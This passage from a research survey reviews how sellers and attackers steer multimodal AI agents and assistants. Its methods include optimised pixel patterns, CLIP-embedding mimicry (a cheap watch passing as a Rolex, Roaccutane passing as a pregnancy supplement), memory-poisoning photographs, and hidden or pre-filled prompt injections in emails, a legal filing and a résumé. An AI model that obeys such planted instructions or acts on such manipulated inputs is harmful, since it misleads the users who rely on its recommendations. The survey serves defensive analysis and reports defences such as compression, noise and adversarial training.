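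Seip and Hein tested 40 products on four open models, against rival products they had not used in the optimisation. On average, the agents chose the seller's product 83.7% of the time with the altered picture and 20.7% of the time with the clean one. The table gives the percentages for the system prompt used in the optimisation, which tells the model to write down a thought before it acts. The last column is for prompts that ask only for an action.

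| Model | Clean picture | PRAC | Direct attack | Visible text | PRAC, action only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5 | 93.3 | 60.2 | 43.2 | 80.8 |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9 | 82.5 | 62.4 | 44.0 | 78.1 |
| Kimi-VL | 20.2 | 97.7 | 78.7 | 23.9 | 98.9 |
| EvoCUA | 21.6 | 75.4 | 59.4 | 35.2 | 64.4 |

The direct attack optimizes the picture to make a reply recommending the product more likely. It averaged 61.1% over all the prompts, but only 32.5% on Qwen3-VL when the agent wrote no thought, probably because the attack targeted the wording of that thought. Writing "Choose this product" across the photograph averaged 35.5%, and any human visitor would notice the text. Two earlier attacks that need no access to the agent's model did no better than unaltered pictures.

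The figures for EvoCUA are less certain than the others because it often kept scrolling instead of choosing, and Seip and Hein excluded those runs. Under one group of prompts, they excluded 38% of the clean runs and 30% of the attacked ones. If the missing choices had all gone against the effect, it would have disappeared. Under the other prompts, PRAC would even then have gained at least 27 percentage points.

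Some agents showed a strong order effect that the clean figures of about 20% don't reflect. When Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL gave only an action, they nearly always chose the first product on the page. The altered picture largely overrode this effect.

Seip and Hein also built a copy of a booking site with eight London listings, each showing a price, a rating and a room type. The target's photograph took up less of the screen than in the clothes shop, and the agent had to weigh real differences between the listings. PRAC raised the target's share from 11.2% to 50.5%, while the direct attack raised it to about 31%. Qwen3-VL booked the target 89.4% of the time, but GLM-4.6V did so only 25.5% of the time. On average, the targets ranked near the middle of the eight listings on price and rating, so Qwen3-VL must often have passed over rooms that were cheaper or better rated. The user loses little in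 the clothes shop, where any of the five shirts would do.

The attack was much weaker with smaller changes. On 12 of the products, a budget of 4/255 reduced how often Qwen3-VL chose the target from 98.6% to 60.3% when the agent wrote a thought, and from 86% to 36.3% when it didn't. Larger models were only somewhat more resistant. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL still chose the target 72% to 80% of the time, and Seip and Hein expect that a longer optimisation would close the gap.

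The seller needs the parameters of the agent's model or of the open model behind it. Pictures made for Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.6V worked almost equally well on three versions that other developers had trained further. On a fourth, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, the rate fell to 58% when the agent wrote out a thought and 35% when it didn't. A seller who doesn't know which agent will visit can optimise one picture on several models at once, but this lowered the rate by 5 to 24 percentage points. These pictures had almost no effect on two small commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the target about 25% of the time, compared with 21% to 24% with clean pictures, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it slightly less often than with clean pictures.

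### A changed preference, or only a changed view of the page?

Seip and Hein designed PRAC to change what the agent attends to rather than how it values what it sees, and their measurements of the attention heads' weights confirm that attention shifted. The altered picture's share of the weight on the screenshot rose from 6.4% to 21.2%. When they ranked the five products by attention weight, the chosen product's average rank was between 1.03 and 1.30, depending on the model, compared with 1.4 to 2.2 when the pictures were unaltered. Choosing at random would give an average of 3.

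Even without an attack, agents tend to choose the products they draw on most. That alone proves little, since a model has to draw on the blue shirt to write "I'll take the blue shirt." The attack is better evidence that a product's weight affects the choice, because the researchers raised the weight and the choices followed.

The published conversations show that attention isn't the whole explanation. Shown an altered photograph of a blue striped shirt, Qwen3-VL described the shirt as having a tree pattern and a "built-in keyboard", and bought it because the keyboard would be useful for typing on the go. The agent had misperceived the shirt, but its reasoning almost made sense given what it perceived. In another conversation, it chose a pair of sunglasses for their stylish design and well-known brand, a reason users would be unlikely to question. These few conversations can't show how common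 either kind of case is.

Products that the agents already favoured were also easier to promote. If the attack worked only by removing rivals from consideration, a product's own appeal shouldn't matter much. Perhaps the altered picture strengthens an existing leaning, although favoured products may just attract attention more easily.

Asking the agent which shirt it would avoid could help to settle this. All the user prompts asked for a product to buy. If the attack affects only attention, the agent might name the altered shirt again, because that shirt would still draw the most attention. If the attack makes the agent value the shirt more, the agent should name it less often. Until somebody runs such a test, PRAC is strong evidence that a hidden pattern can control an agent's choice, but only weak evidence that it changes what the agent values.

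### Edits that anyone can see

Cherep and colleagues (*Visual Persuasion*, 2026) looked for visible changes that make a model choose one picture over another. They assumed each picture has a hidden utility and inferred it from the model's choices, using the formula that reward models use for human comparisons.

To find edits that raise the utility, they adapted methods for improving written prompts. In their own version, an image editor makes two variants of a photograph, and three judges, all running on Gemini 3 Flash, each compare the pair in both orders. A judge's vote counts only if it picks the same picture both times. A language model then uses the judges' reasons to write several new sets of editing instructions for the losing picture, and the best result is compared with the winner. The loop stops when neither picture has a clear advantage, after about 17 rounds on average. Throughout,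 the editor has instructions to keep the underlying product, building or person the same.

Nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then chose between the pictures in four tasks: buying products, booking hotels, buying houses and hiring candidates. Each task had 100 original pictures. Simply telling the editor to make a picture more appealing raised its chance of being chosen by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. The better optimisation methods often added another 10 to 30 points.

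A second set of models described what had changed and grouped the descriptions into themes:

- Hotels gained plants, velvet armchairs, warm lighting and well-dressed guests.
- Houses moved from daylight to dusk, with lit windows, neater lawns and no power lines. Some also gained patios and pools.
- Job candidates swapped casual clothes for suits, stood in offices and smiled at the camera.
- Products moved from plain backgrounds into furnished rooms, often with a person using them.

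Different optimisation methods found similar themes. Cherep and colleagues turned these themes into a written recipe and had the editor apply it in one step. For job candidates, the recipe did slightly better than the optimised pictures. For hotels and houses, it did almost as well, so a hotel owner could use it without running the optimisation or having access to the agent. For products, it did worse than simply asking for a more appealing picture, possibly because a backpack and a bed need different treatment.

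People responded in the same direction. In experiments with 154 participants, they chose the original pictures 29% of the time, the simple edits 59% and the optimised versions 66%. (Each version was paired with both of the others, so these figures add up to about 150%.) The difference between the simple edits and the optimised versions could be due to chance.

People and models differed more when they compared the final pictures from three optimisation methods. People chose them about equally often (52%, 51% and 48%). The largest Qwen3-VL model chose one method's pictures 77% of the time and another's 13%, and all nine models clearly disliked the same method's pictures. The human study was too small to detect slight differences, but it would probably have revealed a gap that large. The models seem to share strong preferences where people have hardly any, even though only one of the models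 served as a judge during the optimisation.

### Rewriting the whole listing

A seller normally controls both the text and the picture in a listing. In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025) altered both for one of eight films or products on a page. GPT-4.1 rewrote the description in small steps, using the agent's choices as feedback, and was not allowed to include false information. The researchers also changed each pixel value in the picture by at most 8/255 of its range, so that public image encoders would match the picture to phrases such as "best choice". They had no access to the agent's parameters.

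An agent running on GPT-4.1 chose the target 59% of the time for films and 71% for products, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. Most of this effect came from the text, since the agent chose the target 59% and 67% of the time with new text alone. Across four models and both tasks, adding the altered picture raised the rate in seven of eight comparisons, by at most 8 percentage points, and left it unchanged in the other. Each figure comes from only 100 trials, so the individual gains are uncertain.

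A separate test changed only the picture, making it resemble a popular search term such as "marble table". This raised the selection rate from 11.8% to 18.8% on GPT-4.1 and from 6.5% to 25.3% on Qwen2.5-VL. An agent that picks a wooden table for a user who wants marble has misperceived the table without changing its preferences.

Simply describing the product as the best also worked, and GPT-4.1 chose such a product 70% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that one of the eight listings was manipulated and asked which, it found the boastful descriptions 98% of the time and the combined text and picture edits 26% of the time. GPT-4.1 therefore often chose products with boastful descriptions even though it could usually identify those descriptions as manipulated when asked to check.

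That method needs to observe the agent's choices while it works. Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *C3H*, tested a seller who never queries the system at all. Their target is a recommender, which ranks many items for each user, and which compresses every picture and text before comparing them. They reasoned that a feature counts for more if it survives the compression and appears in both the words and the picture. Their tool uses public encoders to estimate these two properties for each phrase in the listing:

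survival = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − V)

agreement = T × M

C is how central the phrase is to the text, and V is how much the matching part of the picture stands out. T depends on where the phrase appears (1 in the title, 0.5 in the body), and M is how well the picture matches the phrase. For example, a phrase with C = 0.5 and V = 0.4 has a survival score of 0.7, because it can survive through either the text or the picture. If the phrase is in the title and M is 0.3, its agreement score is 0.3. The tool looks for phrases that rank high on both scores and moves the best two to the front. It also deletes filler and negative words, without adding new ones, and crops or brightens the picture if that helps.

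On a set of short videos, the share of users who received the target among their top 20 recommendations rose from zero to 27%. For beauty products, it rose from zero to between 3% and 6%. When the same edits were tested on a recommender built on a different model, the share reached 10% to 19% if the prompt contained no examples.

These gains should be discounted somewhat. The researchers tested only 9 videos and 14 beauty products, all picked from those the recommender didn't already show prominently, and the recommenders ran on small models. Fifteen other attacks, including one that just introduces spelling mistakes, brought the same videos to between 15% and 20%. Much of the rise therefore seems to come from changing the listing in almost any way, and only the last 8 points or so from tailoring it to the recommender's criteria.

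### Photographs that a recommender remembers

Some recommenders keep a long-term memory of each user, including photographs the user has uploaded. Qian (2026), in *Visual Inception*, altered such photographs so that they would have no effect until they influenced a later recommendation. The changes, again within 8/255, give the photograph a vector close to those of the attacker's chosen concept and of questions the user may ask in future. When the user asks about furniture for a home office, for example, the system retrieves the photograph as evidence of the user's taste.

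In a simulated setting that covered shopping, interior design and travel, the recommendation matched the attacker's goal 85.1% of the time. Some matches would have happened anyway, so Qian also estimated how many depended on the altered photograph. The basic comparison is:

influence = P(goal reached, with the photograph) − P(goal reached, without it)

After this and other checks, Qian attributed 82.3% to the planted memory. Human annotators put the figure at 78.1% for a sample of 500 attacks. The attack also worked on several commercial models, all now old, with success rates from 74% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 80% for GPT-4V. The rate was 61% when only 30% of the later questions overlapped with those used in the optimisation.

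A real attacker would first have to get the photograph into the user's memory. Qian suggests shared and viral pictures as a route, but the experiments used scripted users, and the attack seemed to weaken as the memory grew. A recommendation counted as a match if it was similar enough to the goal, and moving that threshold changed the absolute rates by about 8 points. The 85% figure better describes what can happen once the photograph is in memory than the risk to an ordinary user.

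This attack changes what the system infers about the user. A recommender that has wrongly inferred that someone loves leather sofas will recommend them even though it is working as intended. The rule in OpenAI's Model Spec that inferred preferences must not override explicit instructions would help a user who says "no leather", but not one who doesn't think to mention it.

### Where marketing ends and manipulation begins

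No shopper would accept an invisible pixel pattern as a reason for buying a shirt, so that case is easy. It is harder to say whether a photograph of a house at dusk, or a product title that puts the best feature first, counts as a reason to buy.

Sellers can reasonably defend using pictures that persuade agents, because they have always chosen flattering light and tidied the lawn, and buyers expect it. The edited pictures in the experiments by Cherep and colleagues persuaded people as well as models, so a rule against pictures that persuade agents would also forbid much of ordinary advertising. A clear title and a well-cropped photograph can help anyone see what is for sale. Guan and colleagues call their method an attack, but they define it as working by fitting the recommender's criteria "rather than by deceiving the model". Businesses have long tailored their pages to search engines in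 much the same way.

The main argument on the other side is that delegation removes a safeguard. A user who asks an agent for the best house may get the best-photographed one instead, and can't allow for flattering light in a photograph they never see. Models also have strong preferences where people are nearly indifferent, so sellers can gain from edits that offer human buyers nothing. If every seller makes the same edits, nobody keeps an advantage for long, and the pictures become less informative about what is for sale.

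Some of the edits are also clearly misleading, such as adding a pool to a photograph of a house that has none. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between presentation and substance is fuzzy, and that it can be rational to choose a picture with better amenities. Part of the effect they measured may therefore come from agents responding sensibly to false information. Deleting words can mislead too. A tool that removes negative words from a listing could turn "not waterproof" into "waterproof". Guan and colleagues check that the new text stays similar to the old, but one missing "not" may barely affect a similarity score.

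Comparing a technique's effect on people with its effect on agents would give a rough test of whether it manipulates the agent. Dusk lighting sways both, so it resembles ordinary marketing. PRAC shifted agents' choices by 63 percentage points but should barely affect human shoppers, which marks it as manipulation. The comparison isn't enough on its own, because a seller who enters "100% cotton" in a field that only software reads also influences agents and not people, and this helps a buyer who wants cotton. Unlike the hidden pattern, that entry gives the agent true and relevant information about the shirt.

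An agent can also fail its user when the seller has acted fairly. If two listings offer the same room at the same price, it is fair to photograph one of them at sunset. But an agent that would consistently pay more for that listing has a preference the user can't rely on, even though nobody has attacked the agent.

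## Commercial assistants: tests from outside and attempts seen in use

Seip and Hein found that the altered photographs that made open-model agents buy a particular shirt had little effect on the two small commercial models they tried. Zhang and colleagues had far more success in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, where one altered photograph got every model they tested to recommend a $50 watch over a $440 one. Those models included OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.2, and the researchers had no access to the parameters of these four. The photograph worked by making the models mistake one watch for another, and the researchers did not try to change what the models liked in a watch.

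### A cheap watch with the embedding of a Rolex

Their method uses CLIP, a family of public image encoders that learned from captions. A CLIP encoder turns a whole picture into one list of numbers, called its embedding, and does the same for a phrase. Matching pictures and phrases get embeddings that point in similar directions. Researchers measure this similarity with the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

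The attacker picks a target, such as a photograph of a Rolex, and looks for the altered picture x that maximises this sum over several encoders f:

cos( f(x), f(target) ) + the same term for each other encoder

The perturbation may change each pixel value by no more than the budget, normally 8/255. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with the cheap watch at (1, 0) and the Rolex at (0.6, 0.8), so that their cosine is 0.6. If the perturbation moves the cheap watch to (0.8, 0.6), its new embedding is closer to the Rolex's (cosine 0.96) than to its own original embedding (cosine 0.8).

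Zhang and colleagues ran 15,000 rounds of projected gradient descent, varying the picture slightly as they went so that the result would not depend on the quirks of one encoder. The calculation uses neither the user's question nor the model's reply, so an attacker does not need example answers like those Lan and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose an old technique, from 2016, to show the least that an attacker can do.

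In the watch test, each model saw an entry-level watch beside a Casio G-Shock and advised which to buy. With the original pictures, every model recommended the G-Shock. When the picture of the entry-level watch was altered to match the embedding of a Rolex Submariner, which costs about $10,000, every model recommended the entry-level watch instead.

Another test used ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in assistant. The researchers altered a picture of a watch made of candy to match an Apple Watch, then used it to replace one product's photograph in a screenshot of Amazon's results for "smart watch". Atlas recommended the candy watch and described it as "more premium" than its competitors. The altered picture filled only part of the page, as it would in a real shop, but the researchers did not list it on the site.

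The method can also make models less likely to choose a good product. All six models preferred an Apple Watch to a cheaper Samsung until the Apple picture was altered, within a budget of 4/255, to match the candy watch. Most or all of them then switched (the paper's text and one of its captions disagree on which). A seller would find this harder to exploit than the Rolex trick, because a rival normally supplies its own photographs, but a shop that stocks both brands controls both pictures.

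Zhang and colleagues chose these pictures by hand, and each purchase test used one set of products, so the tests show that such reversals happen but give little idea of how often. A larger experiment with portraits gives a better idea. The researchers altered photographs of ten public figures to make each match each of the others, producing 90 pictures, and asked four models to name the person. The models failed to name the right person 84% to 96% of the time, but they named the person the attacker wanted only 22% to 54% of the time. At 4/255, they almost never named the attacker's choice. Hiding what a picture shows is evidently much easier than making the model see something specific instead. Hiding may be enough for a hotel owner who only wants clear water to go unrecognised.

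### Eight photographs and the words "fake news"

CLIP embeds phrases as well as pictures, so the target can be a few words. Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and Japan's surrender in 1945, to match the phrase "fake news". They then asked six models whether the photographs were authentic, five times for each photograph.

Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview called the pictures fake in all 40 of its answers, and Grok 4.2 did so in 39 (97.5%). The rate was 67.5% for both GPT 5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick, 47.5% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. On seven of the eight photographs, every model gave the wrong verdict at least once.

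Some of the "fake" verdicts may come from visible noise in the altered photographs and not from the phrase they were altered to match. ChatGPT said the moon landing image "appears altered / synthetic", which is literally true of the file it received. In a separate test, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok could all identify the manipulated picture in a pair by its visible noise. Altering the same photographs to match an unrelated phrase, such as "a bowl of fruit", would show how many of the verdicts come from noise. Noise is a poorer explanation where the model denies the event itself, as ChatGPT did when it declared the September 11 attacks fabricated.

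### Printed words and long answers

The attack struggled with pictures that contain prominent text, probably because the models read text well. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot, text included, often worked, but failed when the user asked what the article said about the person. Attacks on pictures of medicine packages needed a budget of 32/255, four times the usual one. With that budget, a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, passed for a pregnancy supplement. Five of the six models called it safe to take during pregnancy in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug.

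A long reply can also expose the error. In one test, Grok chose a worn-out, unbranded pair of shoes over a new pair and praised the worn pair's "Air Jordan styling", a clue that it was not seeing what the user saw. In another, a picture of Tylenol, a common painkiller, had been altered to match Roaccutane. Grok warned that the drug could severely harm a baby and explained the dangers of Roaccutane by name. When asked for a single sentence, Grok still gave the wrong verdict but left out the explanation.

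That matters for the other results because several of the questions required short replies, such as just the bottom line on taking Roaccutane while pregnant, or "left, middle, or right" from Atlas. An attacker who only supplies a product photograph can't control the length of the reply, but many users want a quick answer and lose this check without knowing it.

An assistant that searches the web for an altered picture could collect evidence about the wrong object. Google's reverse image search, for example, returned results about the wrong man for one altered portrait. Having the original picture may not help either. Claude Opus 4.6 was shown a portrait of a woman beside its altered copy and insisted that they were two people of different genders. When the researchers asked which picture was altered, the models chose correctly but still didn't connect it with the original.

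### Honest advice about the wrong watch

Grok's praise would have been sensible if the user had been holding a pair of Air Jordans instead of the worn-out shoes. This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that these attacks leave the model's alignment intact, so safety training has nothing to correct.

On this account, the attack leaves the model's preferences intact and relies on them. The Rolex trick works because the models consistently favour a Rolex over a G-Shock, which lets the attacker predict the result. A model with no consistent preference among watches would be harder to steer.

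But the distinction matters little to the person buying the watch. A faint pattern reversed every model's recommendation, so the stated preference was untrustworthy by the standard set out earlier, even if the model faithfully applied its values to a Rolex that was not in the image.

The claim about alignment also has weaker support in some tests than in others. It rests mainly on how the researchers built the pictures and on a few replies, such as the one about the shoes, that revealed the misperception. The "fake news" test supports the claim less clearly, because "fake news" is a verdict rather than an object, such as a Rolex, that a model can perceive by mistake. The models may have perceived a doctored photograph and honestly reported one, or they may have recognised the moon landing but become more inclined to call it false because of the perturbation. If the second explanation is right,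 someone could match a photograph of a lake to the words "disappointing holiday" and get a bad review from a model that still recognised the water and the shore, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

Their dismissal of training also seems slightly too strong. The models could point to the manipulated picture when asked, so an assistant might learn to mention such noise without being asked, though this is harder than choosing between two pictures after a hint that one is suspect.

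### Transfer rates on newer models

Other researchers have measured how often pictures made on public encoders mislead commercial models. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, and Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, published results in May. The newest figures come from October, from Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model.)

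All three used nearly the same test. The researchers altered 1,000 photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255, so that each matched a different target photograph. A commercial model briefly described the altered photograph and the target separately. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack counted as successful if the rating reached about 0.5.

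| Study | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5.4: 44.5% | Claude Opus 4.6: 76.8% | Gemini 3 Flash: 50.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4: 60.8% | Claude 4.6: 69.2%; Claude 4.7: 76.5% | Gemini 3.1: 70.2% |
| Jia and colleagues, main test | GPT-5.4: 67.2%; GPT-5.5: 69.6% | Claude Opus 4.8: 82.2% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 77.6% |
| Jia and colleagues, August 2026 | GPT-5.6, three versions: 55.7% to 61.4% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |

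The attack success rate on GPT-5.4 rises from 44.5% to 67.2% over these studies. Better attacks seem to explain nearly all of the rise, because each study also ran an older attack, M-Attack-v2, whose success rate on GPT-5.4 hardly varied (37.9%, 36.9% and 38.3%). A company that had tested GPT-5.4 with the older attack would have measured a success rate a little over half of what Jia and colleagues later found.

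New releases have helped only modestly. Against the attack by Jia and colleagues, the GPT-5.6 models did somewhat better than GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 5 somewhat better than Opus 4.8, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than 3.5 Flash. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude 4.7 was easier to mislead than Claude 4.6. Yuan and colleagues found that letting a model reason before it answers made almost no difference, changing the rate by less than three percentage points on each of three models, as one would expect if the model has already misperceived the picture when it starts reasoning.

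The attacker needs several encoders. When Yuan and colleagues used one encoder instead of three, the success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude and 14% on Gemini. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, since the attack by Wang and colleagues takes under two minutes per picture on a data-centre graphics card.

Someone with thousands of photographs to alter might not need a separate pattern for each one. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a single pattern for each target that they could add to any photograph. On photographs not used in training, their method beat the best earlier method of this kind by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0. Both models are now old, and a single pattern for all pictures is harder to make than one tailored to each.

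In all these studies, success means that a model misdescribed a picture. None of them asked the models to choose or recommend anything. If a photograph of Lake A is made to match a rubbish tip, an 81.2% success rate means that Gemini usually describes something like a rubbish tip. It would then be unlikely to recommend swimming there, so in practice a bad description usually leads to a bad recommendation.

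The rates may overstate what a hotel owner could achieve. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o, which did the rating, to concentrate on the main subject and ignore fine details, so a description that mixes a lake with a tip might pass. In a stricter test by Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, the open model they studied also had to deny that the old subject was there. The budget of 16/255 is twice what Zhang and colleagues used in most of their tests, and they concede that even their own changes can be visible in high-resolution pictures. Yuan and colleagues also used pictures of only 224 by 224 pixels, smaller than a typical photograph on a booking site.

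### Why altered behaviour transfers less well than altered perception

Pictures designed to change how a model behaves have a much poorer record. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested such pictures on more than 40 open models and found little or no transfer except between very similar models, though they did not claim that transfer was impossible. Later results mostly agree. The sycophancy images in *VISOR++* had only weak effects on models they weren't trained for, and the shopping attack that redirected attention failed on commercial models.

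Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Imagine two models that give identical answers to every picture but store what they know in different coordinates. For picture x, the first model computes an internal list of H numbers, φ(x), and turns it into a score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results:

score = w · φ(x)

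The second model holds a rotated version of φ(x) and a rotated version of the weights w, so its scores are the same. Any change to the picture therefore affects both scores equally. Now suppose that an attacker works out the most effective change to the first model's internal numbers and makes the same change to the second model's. In the second model's coordinates, that change points in what amounts to a random direction. For large H, the average size of its effect, as a fraction of its effect on the first model, is about:

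√( 2 / (πH) )

Muse Glimmer uses lists of length H = 6,656 for its tokens, so this is about 1%. The change is also as likely to move the score in the wrong direction as in the right one.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture acts on a language model much like a change to its internal numbers, because the picture enters as a list of vectors, not as words. A picture tuned to one model should therefore fail on another unless their internal representations are aligned. In their experiments, pictures did transfer between models whose representations were closely aligned.

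A random rotation exaggerates the difference between real models, which learn from much the same web pages. The explanation also has to account for why misdescription attacks succeed, since they reach the language model by the same route. It can do so if different image encoders represent the look of a Rolex in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this when they optimised random noise to match a phrase about a man smoking, and a smoking figure and fragments of the words appeared in the noise. Any model that recognises ordinary pictures could pick up such features. There is no comparable picture of "value quiet less", so an attacker who wants that effect presumably has to rely on coordinates specific to one model.

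Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the transfer studies tested whether a picture can make a commercial assistant see a lake correctly but judge it worse. The visible edits by Cherep and colleagues did shift the choices of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other commercial models, but those edits changed what the photographs showed, for instance by adding lit windows at dusk. Hidden patterns that turn a model against a city have so far been shown only on open models. A hotel owner has little need for patterns that do this to commercial models, because making the assistant misperceive the lake serves the purpose just as well.

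### What people have tried outside the laboratory

The documented attempts to bias real assistants use words, and many come from ordinary companies. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 different prompts meant to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries.

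Many websites now have "Summarize with AI" buttons, and some companies use them to try to influence an assistant's later answers. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a message already filled in. The message contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company in future conversations as a trusted source, or as the place to go for a certain topic. Some messages also included whole paragraphs of advertising copy. If the assistant stores the instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten clicking the button.

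The pre-filled message gets around a rule that should stop other hidden instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec gives authority to the user but not to text inside a web page or a picture, and the pre-filled message arrives as the user's own. Microsoft notes that once the planted line is in memory, the assistant treats it as a genuine preference of the user. Qian's altered photographs had a similar effect on recommenders in simulations, but they required an optimised image. To plant a line through a pre-filled message, a website owner only has to install a free tool, which its makers advertise as a "growth hack".

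Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they succeeded. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer occurred in its own assistant, Copilot. It examined only links in emails, so the web probably contains many more such prompts. Every prompt came from a real business, and one of these businesses was a security company. The report is good evidence about motive, since these firms evidently thought an assistant's recommendation was worth tampering with.

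*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) describes the same idea in a single document, from a court case this summer. A man representing himself in Connecticut scattered instructions through a filing in tiny white type, telling any AI model that reviewed the document to agree with it. Someone working for the court noticed odd patches of white space and found the text. The court doesn't use AI to process documents, so the instructions had no effect, and the man later called them an "audit" of the court's systems. The judge imposed sanctions anyway, writing that a filing's integrity depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". A shopper who shows an assistant a photograph relies on much the same premise.

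Criminals have also used hidden text. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports findings from the security company Barracuda. One email used an attachment and its password as a lure for the human reader, and also contained hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. These could lead the assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also describes a résumé with hidden text that told an AI screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. Of Barracuda's examples, the résumé comes closest to preference hijacking, because the tool is used to compare applicants. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the email campaign was, and the article gives no success rate for the résumé.

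None of these three reports describes an optimised image in real use. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues still treated such use as a future possibility, discussing what platforms may need to do "if attacks such as the ones we present here start appearing in the wild". Attackers may be holding off because simpler tricks, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, have often achieved what adversarial examples promised, and white text on a white page is easy to produce. That advantage could shrink as developers get better at filtering hidden words. Optimised images are also becoming easier to make now that Jia and colleagues have published their code, and the memory prompts spread among businesses once somebody had packaged them as a tool.

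The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Microsoft could identify the prompts it found because they contained words such as "remember" and "trusted source", and the court employee could see that the spacing was wrong. Altering a product photograph by 8/255 adds no words to search for, and a shopper who bought the wrong watch on an assistant's advice would probably assume the assistant had made a mistake.

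## Defences that have been tested, and what they cost

Before a picture reaches the model, the company that runs the assistant can compress it, resize it or add random noise to try to destroy a pixel pattern too faint for a shopper to see. Each of these methods disrupts many of the tiny brightness changes that make up the pattern, and usually leaves the picture recognisable.

### Cleaning the picture

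Lan and colleagues tried this on LLaVA-1.5, using their altered city photograph and the patches and borders they had trained for landscapes. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model chose the attacker's answer. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and more of it at lower quality settings.

| Cleaning step | City picture | Landscapes with patch | Landscapes with border |
|---|---|---|---|
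| None | 74.1 | 45.0 | 53.3 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 48.2 | 40.0 | 41.7 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 29.6 | 35.0 | 33.3 |
| Shrinking to half size | 31.5 | 36.7 | 38.3 |
| Enlarging to double size | 61.1 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| Weaker noise | 42.6 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Stronger noise | 20.4 | 38.3 | 35.0 |
| Unaltered pictures, no cleaning | 18.5 | 28.3 | 28.3 |

Compression at quality 30 removed about four fifths of the attack's effect on the city picture, and strong noise removed nearly all of it. The patch was more resistant. Even after noise with a standard deviation of 100 brightness steps, enough to ruin a photograph, it stayed 10 points above the unaltered pictures, though that is only 6 answers out of 60.

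Lan and colleagues show examples of the lost detail but don't measure how it affects the model's answers to ordinary questions. They also don't report results for unaltered photographs after cleaning. A noisy picture of a city might get worse reviews even without an attack, in which case 18.5% isn't quite the right baseline.

None of these attacks was adaptive. An attacker who knows which cleaning steps to expect can train the picture to survive them, and Bissenali and colleagues measured how much more accuracy the defender then loses. They used a picture frame that makes Qwen2.5-VL less likely to refuse requests, rather than the one that makes it flatter users. A blur of 0.5 pixels removed most of the ordinary frame's effect, and the model still answered 70% of 265 questions about pictures correctly. A frame trained to survive cleaning kept more than half of its effect at a blur of 1 pixel,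 and the extra training didn't weaken it. Suppressing it fully took either a blur of 1.5 pixels, which lowered accuracy to 64%, or JPEG compression at quality 10, which lowered it to 60%. With so few questions the exact loss is uncertain, but it would affect every user who submits an unaltered picture.

For sound, compression was the defence that reduced accuracy least. MP3 compression at 16 kilobits per second suppressed a clip trained to survive cleaning and lowered accuracy on audio questions by 3.3%, while adding enough noise to suppress it lowered accuracy by 9.2%.

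Cropping seems to have even fewer drawbacks for pictures. Qwen2.5-VL divides a picture into squares, and the frame is exactly one square wide, so shifting the whole picture by two pixels disabled the frame. Trimming 2% from the width and height and enlarging the rest also worked, and accuracy stayed at about 68%. However, Bissenali and colleagues hadn't trained the frame to survive cropping, and they describe doing so as a natural next step. Other attacks may not share this weakness. Zhang and colleagues report that screenshots of their altered pictures still misled reverse image search.

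A company can clean every picture that users upload to its service, but people who run an open model at home have only the protection they install themselves.

### Training the image encoder

Developers can instead make the model less sensitive to small changes to a picture. In adversarial training, they attack their own model, train it to respond correctly to the attacked pictures, and repeat with new attacks on the adjusted model. For a multimodal assistant, they can often retrain the image encoder alone. This should protect valuation as well as perception, because the language model receives the picture only through the encoder. Models without a separate encoder, such as Gemma 4 12B Unified, would need a different approach.

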